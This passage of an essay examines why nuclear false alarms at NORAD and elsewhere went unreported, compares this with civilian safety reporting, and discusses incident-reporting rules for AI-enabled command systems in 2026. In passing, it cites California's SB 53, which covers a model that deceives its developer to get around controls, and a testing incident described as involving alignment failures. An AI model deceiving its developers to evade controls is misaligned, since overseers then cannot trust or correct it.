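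Some entries describe real alarms but make them sound worse than the evidence supports. Baum and colleagues write that Russian nuclear forces went on full alert in January 1995 and prepared to retaliate, although Sokov reported that the alert never reached the launch crews. Phillips's main account of the failed telephone switch in November 1961 says that bomber crews started their engines and had instructions not to take off. In a note added later, a reader who had been a technician at an air base in New York State recalled that the first order was for bombers to fly straight to their targets and attack. One unnamed technician's memory is not enough to overturn the main account.

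Compilations also include doubtful incidents. Baum and colleagues include the alleged launch order on Okinawa, noting that it may never have happened. A compiler who took the story of the phone call to Brzezinski at face value, and could not match it to a documented alarm, could easily count it as an extra one. Phillips puts the start of the November 1979 alarm at 8.50 a.m., which is hard to reconcile with a call at three in the morning.

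These errors are much easier to fix than omissions, because anyone with the original documents can check dates, times and radar sites. Correcting them would add or remove only a few entries in the published lists. The files released for just 18 months of 1979 and 1980 added four alarms to the five already public, so omissions are probably the larger problem.

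## Why alarms go unreported: studies of military and civilian reporting

People who compile lists of false alarms can't recover one that nobody wrote down or passed on. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan argued that nuclear organisations tend to lose information about such alarms, and used the American nuclear forces to compare two theories of accidents.

High reliability theory grew out of research at Berkeley on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which do dangerous work with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions the theory's supporters consider important, including leaders who put safety first, backup channels, a strong shared culture and learning from near-misses. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, published in 1984, holds that some accidents are unavoidable in systems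 that have parts interacting in complicated ways and leave little time to recover. Sagan added organisational politics to Perrow's theory. People in an organisation have their own interests, including avoiding looking responsible for a failure.

### Sagan's argument

The people who know most about a mistake are often those who made it, or their commanders, and an honest report could damage their careers. They may leave the mistake out of their reports, or blame it on someone or something else.

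Officials did something similar when they attributed the June 1980 alarms to a cheap chip. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, took a circuit board to a House hearing in May 1981 and pointed out the type of chip that had been "the culprit" (House Committee on Government Operations, *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981). But he also said that the remedy was better design and management. Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, thought that blaming and retraining staff, or writing another procedure, mainly relieved managers' anxiety by letting them be seen to act (Reason, 1997).

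Loyalty to the unit also discourages reporting. High reliability theorists think a strong military culture improves safety, because people who share the same standards need less supervision. Sagan thought this culture also gave them a reason to protect the unit from outsiders. NORAD's briefers, for example, avoided a sensitive subject when Senator Hart visited.

In 1982, the House committee asked for quarterly reports on the modernisation of NORAD's computers. The Pentagon answered that this was "a little much for us to do". The head of GAO later found no evidence that Congress was receiving the reports (Bowsher, 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

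Classification limits learning inside an organisation as well as outside it. Specialised units often know little about each other's work, and secrecy rules make it harder for them to find out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked their paperwork on the test-data errors of March 1980 "close hold", a label that restricts documents to a few readers. Crews preparing to test other sensors could have learned from those errors but may never have heard of them. Blair (2014) argued in a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapon accidents that secrecy had allowed the risks to escape democratic control and "even to escape notice".

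The last part of the argument concerns backups. When a backup catches an error, officers can treat that as proof that the system is safe and pay less attention to the part that failed. Hart and Goldwater came close to this reasoning when they wrote that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980. Backups may also share a weakness that nobody has noticed. After a telephone failure cut SAC off from the Greenland radar in November 1961, investigators found that the supposedly separate routes all ran through one relay station in Colorado.

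People can also get used to frequent faults. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA staff had come to accept damage in the shuttle's booster rockets because every earlier flight had returned safely. American warning officers held thousands of conferences a year that ended harmlessly, and Marshal Shulman of the State Department complained of complacency about false alerts.

According to the National Security Archive, Sagan concluded that defence officials had persuaded themselves the system was "foolproof". He thought the same alarms could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

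Sagan's theory fits the missing record of equipment faults, but technicians may not have been required to keep a log. If so, they could have left faults unrecorded without meaning to hide them. NORAD also took some failures seriously. Its investigators spent four months trying to reproduce the fault behind the November 1979 alarm.

### Evidence that the military learned

Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied to Sagan in a 1994 essay, "A Strawman Speaks Up". He objected that the group had never promised organisations without accidents, and said it had tried to describe how some manage to have so few.

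NORAD's repairs after June 1980 support the more optimistic view. Hart and Goldwater listed many of them in an appendix. Technicians checked more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires and corrected the wiring errors they found. Consultants helped add a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a number calculated from the message so the receiver can detect changes in transit.

SAC's duty officer now usually compared NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. GAO reported that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning message. In January 1981 the Air Force also opened an office responsible for the technical integrity of the whole warning chain.

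NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980, before these repairs. The National Security Archive took the difference as evidence that the command had learned something from the first alarm.

The military remembered the practical lesson of NORAD's 1979 false alarm but got part of the history wrong. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article by Smith, an Air Force public affairs writer, uses the alarm to introduce a unit that keeps tests from being mistaken for attacks. The article says that command centres notified the president, but Carter had complained that nobody told him immediately.

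The repairs did not end false warnings. In May 1981 DeLauer told a House subcommittee that the repaired system had "performed without flaw" since the previous November. In September 1985 Bowsher told the same subcommittee that NORAD had addressed the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures, but that "false events have not stopped" and NORAD was still working on the problem.

Bowsher gave no dates or numbers, and some of these events may never have appeared on a screen outside NORAD. His testimony is still strong evidence of undisclosed alarms because it came from an official auditor, and it supports Blair's claim that warning failures continued after 1980. NORAD had reported no threat assessment conferences for 1981 to 1983, so the false events of those years must have been resolved at a lower level or recorded as something else.

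Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the conclusions of high reliability theory are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, tries to combine high reliability theory with normal accident theory, arguing that a complex system will inevitably have incidents but that an organisation that learns from them can become highly reliable over time.

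A similar combination makes the American record easier to explain. NORAD was good at repairing failures that had embarrassed it in front of the president, Congress and the press. There is much less evidence that it learned from small failures. Before June 1980 it kept no record of many of them, so it could hardly have learned from them systematically.

### The case for secrecy

Officials also had reasons for secrecy other than protecting themselves. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that the Pentagon admitted in June 1980 it would not have disclosed the failures if hints had not leaked.

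An attacker could exploit details of how a warning system fails. If the attacker knew that officers distrusted a track from a single radar, or that they suspected a computer fault whenever the number of missiles changed at random, the attacker could try to make a real attack look like a malfunction. The attacker could also send false data beforehand so that crews stopped believing their screens. Hart and Goldwater had already raised this danger in their public report.

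Publicity could also weaken deterrence, which depends on what the other side believes. Bowsher quoted a Pentagon official who told Congress that the command system "must of itself be absolutely credible". If Soviet leaders had thought American warning systems were unreliable, they might have hoped to destroy American missiles on the ground. Or they might have feared an accidental American launch and put their own forces on higher alert.

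Officials also worried about allies. When the State Department briefed NATO governments in November 1979, it wanted to counter any Soviet attempt to "cast doubt on the reliability of our nuclear control".

Most of these harms did not visibly follow the disclosures of 1979 and 1980. NATO still approved the new American missiles for Europe on 12 December 1979, a month after the November alarm. Borning reports that the Pentagon saw no rise in Soviet readiness after the alarm of 3 June 1980. There is no public evidence that anyone used the disclosures to blind or deceive the warning system, but this is weak reassurance because both governments would probably have kept any such attempt secret.

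GAO thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", which is an argument for secrecy. But diplomatic papers released since show an angry exchange of notes and nothing close to a military confrontation. Brezhnev was also reacting partly to misleading press reports, so more accurate disclosure might have done less harm.

Congress's auditors published weaknesses that would have been far more useful to an attacker than news of a false alarm. In 1981 GAO reported that the computers inside Cheyenne Mountain still lacked an uninterruptible power supply. In September 1985 Bowsher said publicly that, without one, the system would lose power for five or six minutes whenever commercial power failed. A missile from a nearby submarine could have covered much of its flight in that time. The Air Force did not expect to finish the new supply until November.

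Disclosure may also have helped NORAD get funding. Before the November 1979 alarm, NORAD had failed to get money for a separate test computer, but afterward it got a $16 million test facility. The approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the facility began operating in September 1980.

Publicity may not have been the only reason for the test facility. Hartinger, NORAD's commander, called the facility one of the major remaining tasks in March 1980, before the June headlines and the Senate inquiry. The November alarm might have persuaded the Air Force to pay for it even if the newspapers had never found out. But that alarm was public, and in December Hart had asked about testing on the live computer. The papers released so far on the alarms that stayed secret do not describe any repair on this scale.

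The case for secrecy is convincing for technical details, especially sensor settings and unrepaired faults, but much weaker for yearly totals. The case for withholding exact dates falls in between, because the Soviet military knew when it launched its own missiles and could have worked out which launches had worried American officers. Congress's auditors already separated the two kinds of information. Bowsher testified publicly but discussed the main weaknesses in a closed session, and GAO put its assessment of the system's capabilities in a classified report.

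### What American forces had to report

Reporting rules are a simpler explanation for some of the missing records. American officers use code words to send urgent reports of nuclear mishaps up the chain of command. The best-known categories are for mishaps involving weapons, so false alarms do not fit them.

| Category | What it covers | Does it include a false alarm of attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken Arrow | An accident involving a nuclear weapon, such as a fire, contamination or the loss of a bomb | No |
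| Bent Spear | A significant weapon incident that is less serious than an accident | No |
| Dull Sword | A lesser safety problem with a weapon or its equipment | No |
| NUCFLASH | An event that could create a risk of nuclear war | Sometimes |

The wording for NUCFLASH in the now-public versions of the Joint Chiefs' reporting manual closely follows the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow, and has the same gaps. Under that wording, a radar track like the one off Oregon in October 1979 could qualify if officers took it seriously enough, but a failed computer chip probably would not. The rules in force in 1979 may have been worded differently.

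NORAD could also convene a review board, as it did after the November 1979 alarm, but it is unclear how serious an event had to be to prompt one. If the threshold was high, minor false alarms would have produced no report under either the national categories or NORAD's own rules.

A reporting category makes it more likely that a record exists, but not that the public will hear of it. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. The military reported it internally under the category Bent Spear, and the public learned of it within about a week because officers told a newspaper.

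### Aviation and nuclear power

Civilian industries have had to solve a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

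The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, began collecting the reports instead.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works much the same way. NASA's staff remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was not deliberate and did not involve a crime or an accident. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has lately received around 100,000 a year. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA warns against using them to estimate how often a type of incident happens.

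ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European safety association, divides learning into five steps: reporting an event, analysing it, planning a correction, carrying it out and checking that it worked. Failure at any step prevents learning, so collecting reports is not enough.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they were very close. The data existed before the collision, but nobody acted on it in time.

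Nuclear power plants in the United States have less choice about what to report. Federal rules require them to file a written report on specified events, such as an unplanned emergency shutdown, normally within 60 days. The regulator publishes these reports, and the country's roughly 95 reactors now file a few hundred a year. The number fell sharply after the regulator narrowed the list of reportable events in 1984, so that drop isn't evidence that the plants had become safer.

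At nuclear power plants too, reports did not always reach the people who needed them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, though nobody was hurt. Eighteen months later operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates lessons among plants but keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential.

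Reporting also takes time and people. Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge*, studied two nuclear plants over several years and found that how attention, knowledge and resources were distributed affected whether staff recognised potential problems. A plant that lacked these could come closer to disaster even if nobody was hiding anything. GAO reported that NORAD was short of money for testing and spent nearly $3 million a year adapting unsuitable software. NORAD may therefore also have had difficulty recognising problems.

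### Does protection from punishment increase reporting?

In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that protected air traffic controllers and other aviation staff from punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and kept the reports confidential. The Danish air traffic service had received about 15 reports in the previous year, and it received more than 900 in the first year under the new system.

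Besides granting immunity, the law made reporting compulsory and silence an offence, and managers campaigned to win the controllers' trust. The increase in reports is far too large to reflect a real change in the number of mistakes, but nobody can tell how much of it came from immunity alone.

The likelihood of being caught also affects reporting. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that automatically detected when aircraft came too close together. Michal Tamuz found that voluntary reports to NASA increased afterwards. Pilots who expected the software to detect an incident had a reason to report it first and claim immunity. This suggests that promises of immunity encourage more reporting when automatic records make incidents hard to hide.

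Research in other industries also suggests that the way managers treat people who report affects how much goes unreported. Tahira Probst and colleagues compared injury records at 38 American construction firms in 2008. Firms with a poor safety climate had failed to report 81 per cent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 per cent at firms with a good climate.

### Why more reports need not mean more danger

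The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. Suppose an organisation has 200 faults in a year and staff report 5 per cent of them, or 10. If it then cuts the faults to 100 and persuades staff to report half, it will have 50 reports. Anyone who looks only at the reports will think the danger has grown fivefold, even though it has halved.

Amy Edmondson found a real case of this in the 1990s while studying medication errors in hospital units. She had expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Further research in the same units suggested that nurses on the better-led teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. Cooke's theory predicts a similar pattern over time, in which encouraging people to report more makes incidents less severe.

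Researchers can separate danger from willingness to report by looking at events that are hard to hide. In the American warning system, the closest equivalents are threat assessment conferences and alarms that sent crews to their bombers. Threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980, while the number of display conferences on possible threats kept rising. Better detection and safer handling would produce this pattern, but so would the rule changes that Marsh described. NORAD's figures therefore can't show whether the system had become safer or more dangerous.

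### What a secret organisation could copy

Reason named five conditions that encourage people to report: protection from discipline, confidentiality, separation of those who collect reports from those who punish, useful feedback, and a form that is easy to fill in. None of these requires publishing the reports. The nuclear power industry's institute shares lessons within a closed group, and the American military has long promised confidentiality to witnesses in aircraft safety investigations so that they will speak frankly. A warning command could likewise promise confidentiality and share lessons within a closed group.

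Some of the conditions would be harder to meet. Removing an officer's name from a report does little to protect him when only a handful of people were on duty. NASA could not receive classified reports from NORAD's crews without special arrangements, so the military would need a neutral body with security clearances. Secrecy would also restrict feedback, since a crew in Colorado might not be allowed to learn what had gone wrong at a satellite station in Australia.

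Immunity from punishment also mainly influences an organisation's junior staff. It might have persuaded NORAD's technicians to log equipment faults before June 1980, which would have left fewer alarms unrecorded. It would have done much less to make known alarms public, because generals and senior civilians decided to keep those quiet. They were worried about the warning system's reputation and had little reason to fear punishment for reporting a fault. Only an outside body with a right to the records, such as a congressional committee or its auditors, could have overruled them.

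## Reporting incidents in AI-enabled command systems

In an AI-enabled command system, machine-learning software filters or combines warning data, assesses it, or recommends what to do. This software learns patterns from examples, whereas NORAD's computers in 1980 followed rules that programmers had written. No published rule in force in 2026 clearly requires a military to report a false alarm caused by such software. Bills before the US Congress would create such a requirement for the Pentagon, and some also cover near misses.

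### What officials have said about AI in nuclear command

American officers have been fairly open about wanting AI in the nuclear command system, but much less open about where they already use it. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials expect AI to play important and perhaps critical roles. It could speed up decisions, help orders reach the forces securely, and help people who work on intelligence, maintenance and logistics. The same officials stressed that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons. The War Zone quotes one of them, Neuman, telling the audience that AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it".

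General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, similarly said in 2024 that AI could inform commanders faster but must not make the decisions for them. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Around 2020, NORAD tested Pathfinder, a machine-learning program for air defence that combined readings from several kinds of sensor to help officers spot aircraft. Officials have not publicly described any machine-learning software that judges whether a missile attack is under way. Outsiders can't tell whether such software is secret or doesn't exist.

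The official promises also cover only the decision to launch. A false alarm begins much earlier, when a computer processes a signal and an officer sees the result. Governments could let software filter which signals reach the officer without breaking any of these promises.

### Why machine-learning faults are easy to miss

A classifier is a program that sorts what a sensor detects into categories. It might give each tracked object a score between 0 and 1 for how likely that object is to be a hostile missile. If the score goes above a set level, such as 0.8, the program alerts an officer.

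In June 1980, a faulty chip made the missile counts on American screens change at random, so officers soon suspected the equipment. An AI classifier's mistake would probably look like any other assessment, which would make it harder to notice.

A score can also be badly wrong without setting off an alarm. Suppose a rocket carrying a weather satellite gets 0.7 when it should have got 0.01. The officer sees nothing because 0.7 is below the alert level. Engineers will learn about the mistake only if they keep every score and check them later. The next rocket of the same type might get 0.85 and set off an alarm.

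If an officer sees a high score, checks the radar and dismisses the warning, the override may also go unrecorded. A system that keeps only the final status of each track would record "no threat", just as it would if the software had classified the track correctly.

Engineers may later be unable to reproduce the fault. NORAD's investigators had this problem after the November 1979 alarm, but they still had the equipment. Developers regularly replace machine-learning models with newly trained versions, and a new version may handle the same data correctly without anyone knowing why. If developers train it on the officer's correction, that training can help remove the fault before anyone has investigated it. To establish what happened, an investigator would need the old model and the exact data it received.

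Investigators may also face software that combines satellite and radar data into one score. If only that score survives, they can't tell which sensor's data caused an error or whether the satellite and radar data conflicted. In 1980, officers could compare NORAD's display with one fed directly by the sensors.

It is also hard to define an error. Giving a harmless rocket a score of 0.3 isn't necessarily a mistake, since the score implies that the object is probably harmless. Engineers normally check that such scores are calibrated, which means that about 30 per cent of all tracks scoring 0.3 should turn out to be hostile. There have been no real attacks with which to test a nuclear warning system this way, so engineers have to use simulated ones. The result then depends on how realistic the simulations are.

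But because there are no real attacks in peacetime, every score above the alert level is a false alarm, and a computer could count these automatically. It could also store every score and every action by an officer at little cost. If designed to do so, an AI-enabled warning system could therefore leave a much better record than NORAD's did in 1980.

The usual tally of warning conferences would miss errors that officers catch before they lead to a conference. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 objects in a year, officers override 95 of those flags at their desks, and only the other five lead to conferences. The tally will show five false alarms.

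### Is AI a new kind of problem?

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig suggests that AI may differ from older computing only in degree, because people already base nuclear decisions on information that computers have processed. He is tentative about this and acknowledges that he has not reviewed the literature on AI in nuclear decisions.

Podvig based the argument on how officers behaved in June 1980. They gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers, even though they could see sensor data that showed no attack. He asked readers to imagine that the display had instead been an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. A call to NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its conclusion.

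Podvig also noticed that the officers' checklists gave them no way to record that they distrusted the machine and didn't know why it was behaving that way. They apparently didn't feel able to improvise one. He particularly criticized SAC for sending its crews to their aircraft again on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing errors. He concluded that having a human in the loop guarantees very little, and that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the technology.

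Podvig is probably right about the officers. Older computers were also hard to understand. NORAD's engineers, for example, could not make the suspect chip fail again.

But a difference in degree can matter a great deal for record-keeping. In 1980 engineers could test circuits, identify the likely faulty part and change the format of the messages. A large machine-learning model contains millions or billions of numerical settings, and there may be no single one that caused an error. The best evidence is a stored copy of the model and its inputs, which will exist only if someone planned to keep it.

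The gap in the checklists might be easy to fix. If officers had a simple way to mark an output as untrustworthy, they could tell the other command posts about their doubts and create a record at the same time.

### American military rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It sets standards for testing these weapons and requires senior officials to review some of them, but it does not create a general duty to report AI failures. The directive applies to weapon systems, so software that only assesses warnings probably falls outside it.

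On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to provide an updated directive within 90 days and to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or whether any new version covers incidents.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, comes closer to a reporting rule. Congress passes such an act each year to set Pentagon policy. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Section 1513 requires a security framework for military AI that includes incident reporting. Lawfare says the resulting standards will become requirements in relevant contracts. Contractors may therefore have to report some incidents to the Pentagon.

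But the framework is mainly about security, including theft and deliberate tampering, so it is much better suited to cases where an enemy corrupts a model than to cases where a model makes a mistake. Section 1512 has a similar focus and called for a report on threats and security measures by 31 August 2026, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Neither section appears to require anyone to tell the public about an incident.

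In June 2026 the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents. The House of Representatives' bill for the 2027 defence act includes the proposed reporting programme for the Department of Defense. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's draft from May, and later versions may differ.

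The draft would require prompt reports to a single Pentagon official. Reportable incidents include unintended harm, behaviour outside approved limits and a serious loss of performance. They also include near misses, which the draft describes as behaviour that "could have resulted in significant unintended operational, safety, or security harm". The official would decide whether each incident needed a local response or a wider one. After the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that it had made any fixes in its correction plan before it continued to use the system.

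Congress would receive a report every year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and the main trends. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The Pentagon would not have to publish it, but a congressional committee could. Publication would give outsiders a regular series of figures, which they probably never had for NORAD's conferences.

The draft sets no deadline beyond "prompt", and Wiley Rein found it unclear who would have to report. The draft protects people from punishment only "on the basis of that report alone", so a commander might still discipline an officer for the reported mistake. If an officer overrode a false warning in two minutes, a commander could also argue that the near-miss clause didn't apply because serious harm was never likely.

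The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. It is unclear who outside the Pentagon could read the repository.

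Two other Senate bills would be useful mainly for the records they would create. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require logs, audits and record retention before the Pentagon could deploy a "high-consequence" AI application. The bill gives nuclear command as an example, but its compulsory list covers AI that selects nuclear targets or launches nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Defense might have to designate warning software separately.

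Gillibrand's detailed definition of an incident mostly covers stolen models, foreign spies and corrupted data. It also includes "materially concerning model behavior" that the Pentagon did not already know about, but a single wrong score might not qualify.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require records of "human operator actions" as well as the software's data and logic. A later reviewer could then see an override. However, like Directive 3000.09, the bill is limited to weapon systems.

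None of these proposals had become law by mid-October 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported that the House committee had approved its bill with the incident programme included. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed a bill, but in the Senate only the committee had approved one. In July a motion to start the Senate's debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

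### Civilian laws and international declarations

Rules outside the Pentagon are even less likely to reveal a military false alarm.

| Document | Must anyone report a military AI incident? | Who receives reports | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, if the system is purely military | National authorities, for civilian systems | No general duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary |
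| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | No | Nobody | Nothing about individual incidents |
| REAIM summit documents (2023–2026) | No | Nobody | Nothing, though states may share lessons |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | No | Nobody | National policies on human control, if states choose to publish them |

The EU's AI Act has the most precise deadlines. The provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. But an incident is serious only if it leads to actual harm, so most near misses would not have to be reported, even in a civilian system. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for many systems, and EU lawmakers took up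 the proposal in 2026.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

California's public records law does not apply to the individual reports, and the first yearly summary is due in 2027. As with NORAD's conference totals, readers of the summary will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not what happened in each. A developer might also never find out that its model had failed inside a secret command post.

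The international documents are not binding. The United States launched the political declaration in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It asks governments to make military AI auditable and to test it properly. An early version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final text dropped that line.

REAIM is a series of summits on responsible military AI. The document from the 2024 summit in Seoul encouraged states to exchange good practices and lessons. About 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed a new document, but the United States and China did not.

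The UN resolution of December 2025 is the only one of these documents about AI in nuclear command. It calls on nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep people in control, but several of those states voted against it. A published policy could be useful, but it would not show how often the software had been wrong. It is unclear whether the General Assembly went further in its 2026 session.

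### How civilian AI incidents came out in 2026

Civilian organisations disclosed some AI incidents much faster than governments disclosed most nuclear false alarms. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an incident while testing an Anthropic model. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* within about three months, in October, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same month.

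Outsiders could compare the tester's account with the developer's, whereas in 1979 and 1980 nearly all the early information came from the Pentagon. This comparison is not entirely fair to the military, because the institute's test had affected a real software project outside its control, so the incident would have been difficult to keep secret. Detailed accounts of it were also less likely to help a foreign attacker than details of a missile warning system would be.

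Two AI companies have also given outside evaluators regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

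These arrangements separate the power to redact a report from the power to block it. A warning command usually has both powers because it can classify the whole report. If the companies' redactions are visible, readers also know that something is missing and can ask about it. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 for almost 32 years, so it could not ask about it.

However, the companies chose the evaluators and agreed to the terms, and no law appears to require them to continue. Congress's auditors were in a stronger position in the 1980s because the Pentagon had not chosen them.

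### Which reporting designs would help?

The simplest proposal is to require automatic logs. These would prevent a repeat of the largest known gap in the American record, the equipment faults that nobody wrote down before June 1980. The logs should cover what officers did as well as what the software produced. An office outside the unit should hold a copy, so that nobody in the unit could change the logs unnoticed.

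An enemy who obtained the logs could study them to learn which signals fool the classifier. That risk justifies guarding the logs closely, but developers still need them to repair the software. A more practical danger is that nobody reads them. For example, the close calls near Reagan National Airport were already in the data before the 2025 collision.

A confidential channel for near-miss reports would collect information that logs don't contain. An officer might report that the crew had stopped trusting the software weeks earlier, or that a supervisor had discouraged overrides. NASA's programme for pilots is the obvious model. Because warning crews are small, a report could be traced to a particular shift. The body running the channel could make this harder by holding reports for several months and sending out lessons in batches.

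Independent investigators would probably do more than either of these to reveal alarms that commanders would rather keep quiet. They would need security clearances, access to the logs and stored models, and the right to inform Congress without a commander's approval. Contractors might resist because the models are commercially valuable. Wiley Rein also warned that broad reporting rules could make companies less willing to share unfinished models with the government.

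The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could do part of this work. The Senate committee's bill would have the office check that AI systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The office would also be less independent than GAO, because it belongs to the department whose systems it would investigate.

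Delayed release has a mixed record. Under an existing US rule, most classified papers of historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, but the papers on the alarms of June 1978 and May 1980 took more than 30 years to come out. Agencies can claim exemptions, and someone usually has to review old memoranda page by page.

AI incident reports could avoid much of this work by following a standard form. Officials could decide in advance which fields would become public and when. A reviewer would then have to give a reason for withholding a particular field, instead of reading the whole file to decide what could safely be released.

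Governments could also notify each other of false alarms. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow lets the country that had the false alarm judge whether it created a risk of war. A better test would be whether the alarm caused something the other side might see, such as bombers starting their engines or a command aircraft taking off. If it did, the government would have to send a notice immediately.

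Promptly telling the other side about a false alarm might stop two warning systems from reacting to each other's alerts. But in a crisis the other side might suspect a trick, and few militaries would want to admit that their software had mistaken a harmless rocket for an attack. Exchanging yearly totals would be easier to accept but would not help in an emergency. Given that the joint data exchange centre never opened, this kind of sharing is probably the least likely of the proposals to happen soon.

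### A worked example

Suppose a foreign country launches a commercial satellite at 02:14:00. Twenty seconds later, an American classifier scores the rocket 0.91 as a hostile missile, which is above the alert threshold of 0.80, so a warning appears. The duty officer sees that the path does not lead toward North America, finds no radar track, and checks a list of announced launches. At 02:16:05, the officer overrides the warning. No forces move, and officers hold only a routine missile display conference.

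The alarm lasted 105 seconds and did no harm. Without special arrangements, the only lasting record might be one more conference counted in a yearly total, with no mention of the software. An investigator would need the following information to reconstruct what happened.

| What the system must log | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The original data from each sensor, with times | To see whether the sensors or the software caused the mistake |
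| A copy of the model, its version number and the alert level | To run the same data again after an update |
| Every score for the track, including those below 0.80 | To see whether the score jumped suddenly or rose gradually |
| What each command post's screen displayed | To find out whether other officers saw the same warning |
| The time of the override, the evidence the officer checked and a short reason | To distinguish a sound decision from a lucky guess |
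| Messages to other posts and any change in readiness | To establish how far the warning spread |
| The results from the next version of the model | To check whether the update removed the fault or only hid it |

The system could record most of these entries automatically. The officer would have to supply the reason, but one sentence written soon after the event would be enough. Crews would probably skip a long form or fill it in carelessly.

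The people who need to know would not all need the same details:

- The other command posts should hear within seconds or minutes, so that nobody acts on the score.
- The engineers responsible for the classifier should receive the data that day, and should not update the model until they have saved a copy.
- The Pentagon's incident official and the independent investigator should receive the log within a few days.
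- The congressional committees should get the full account in a classified yearly report, or immediately if forces had moved.
- The launching country would not normally need a notice, since no forces moved. If American bombers had started their engines, Washington should tell it at once.

Most of the rules in force would not require these reports. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and nobody suffered the kind of harm that most of SB 53 covers. The House and Senate committee proposals would come closest to requiring them, if the Pentagon accepted that the event was a near miss.

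| Information | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| That a false alarm happened | Yes, in a yearly total | Yes |
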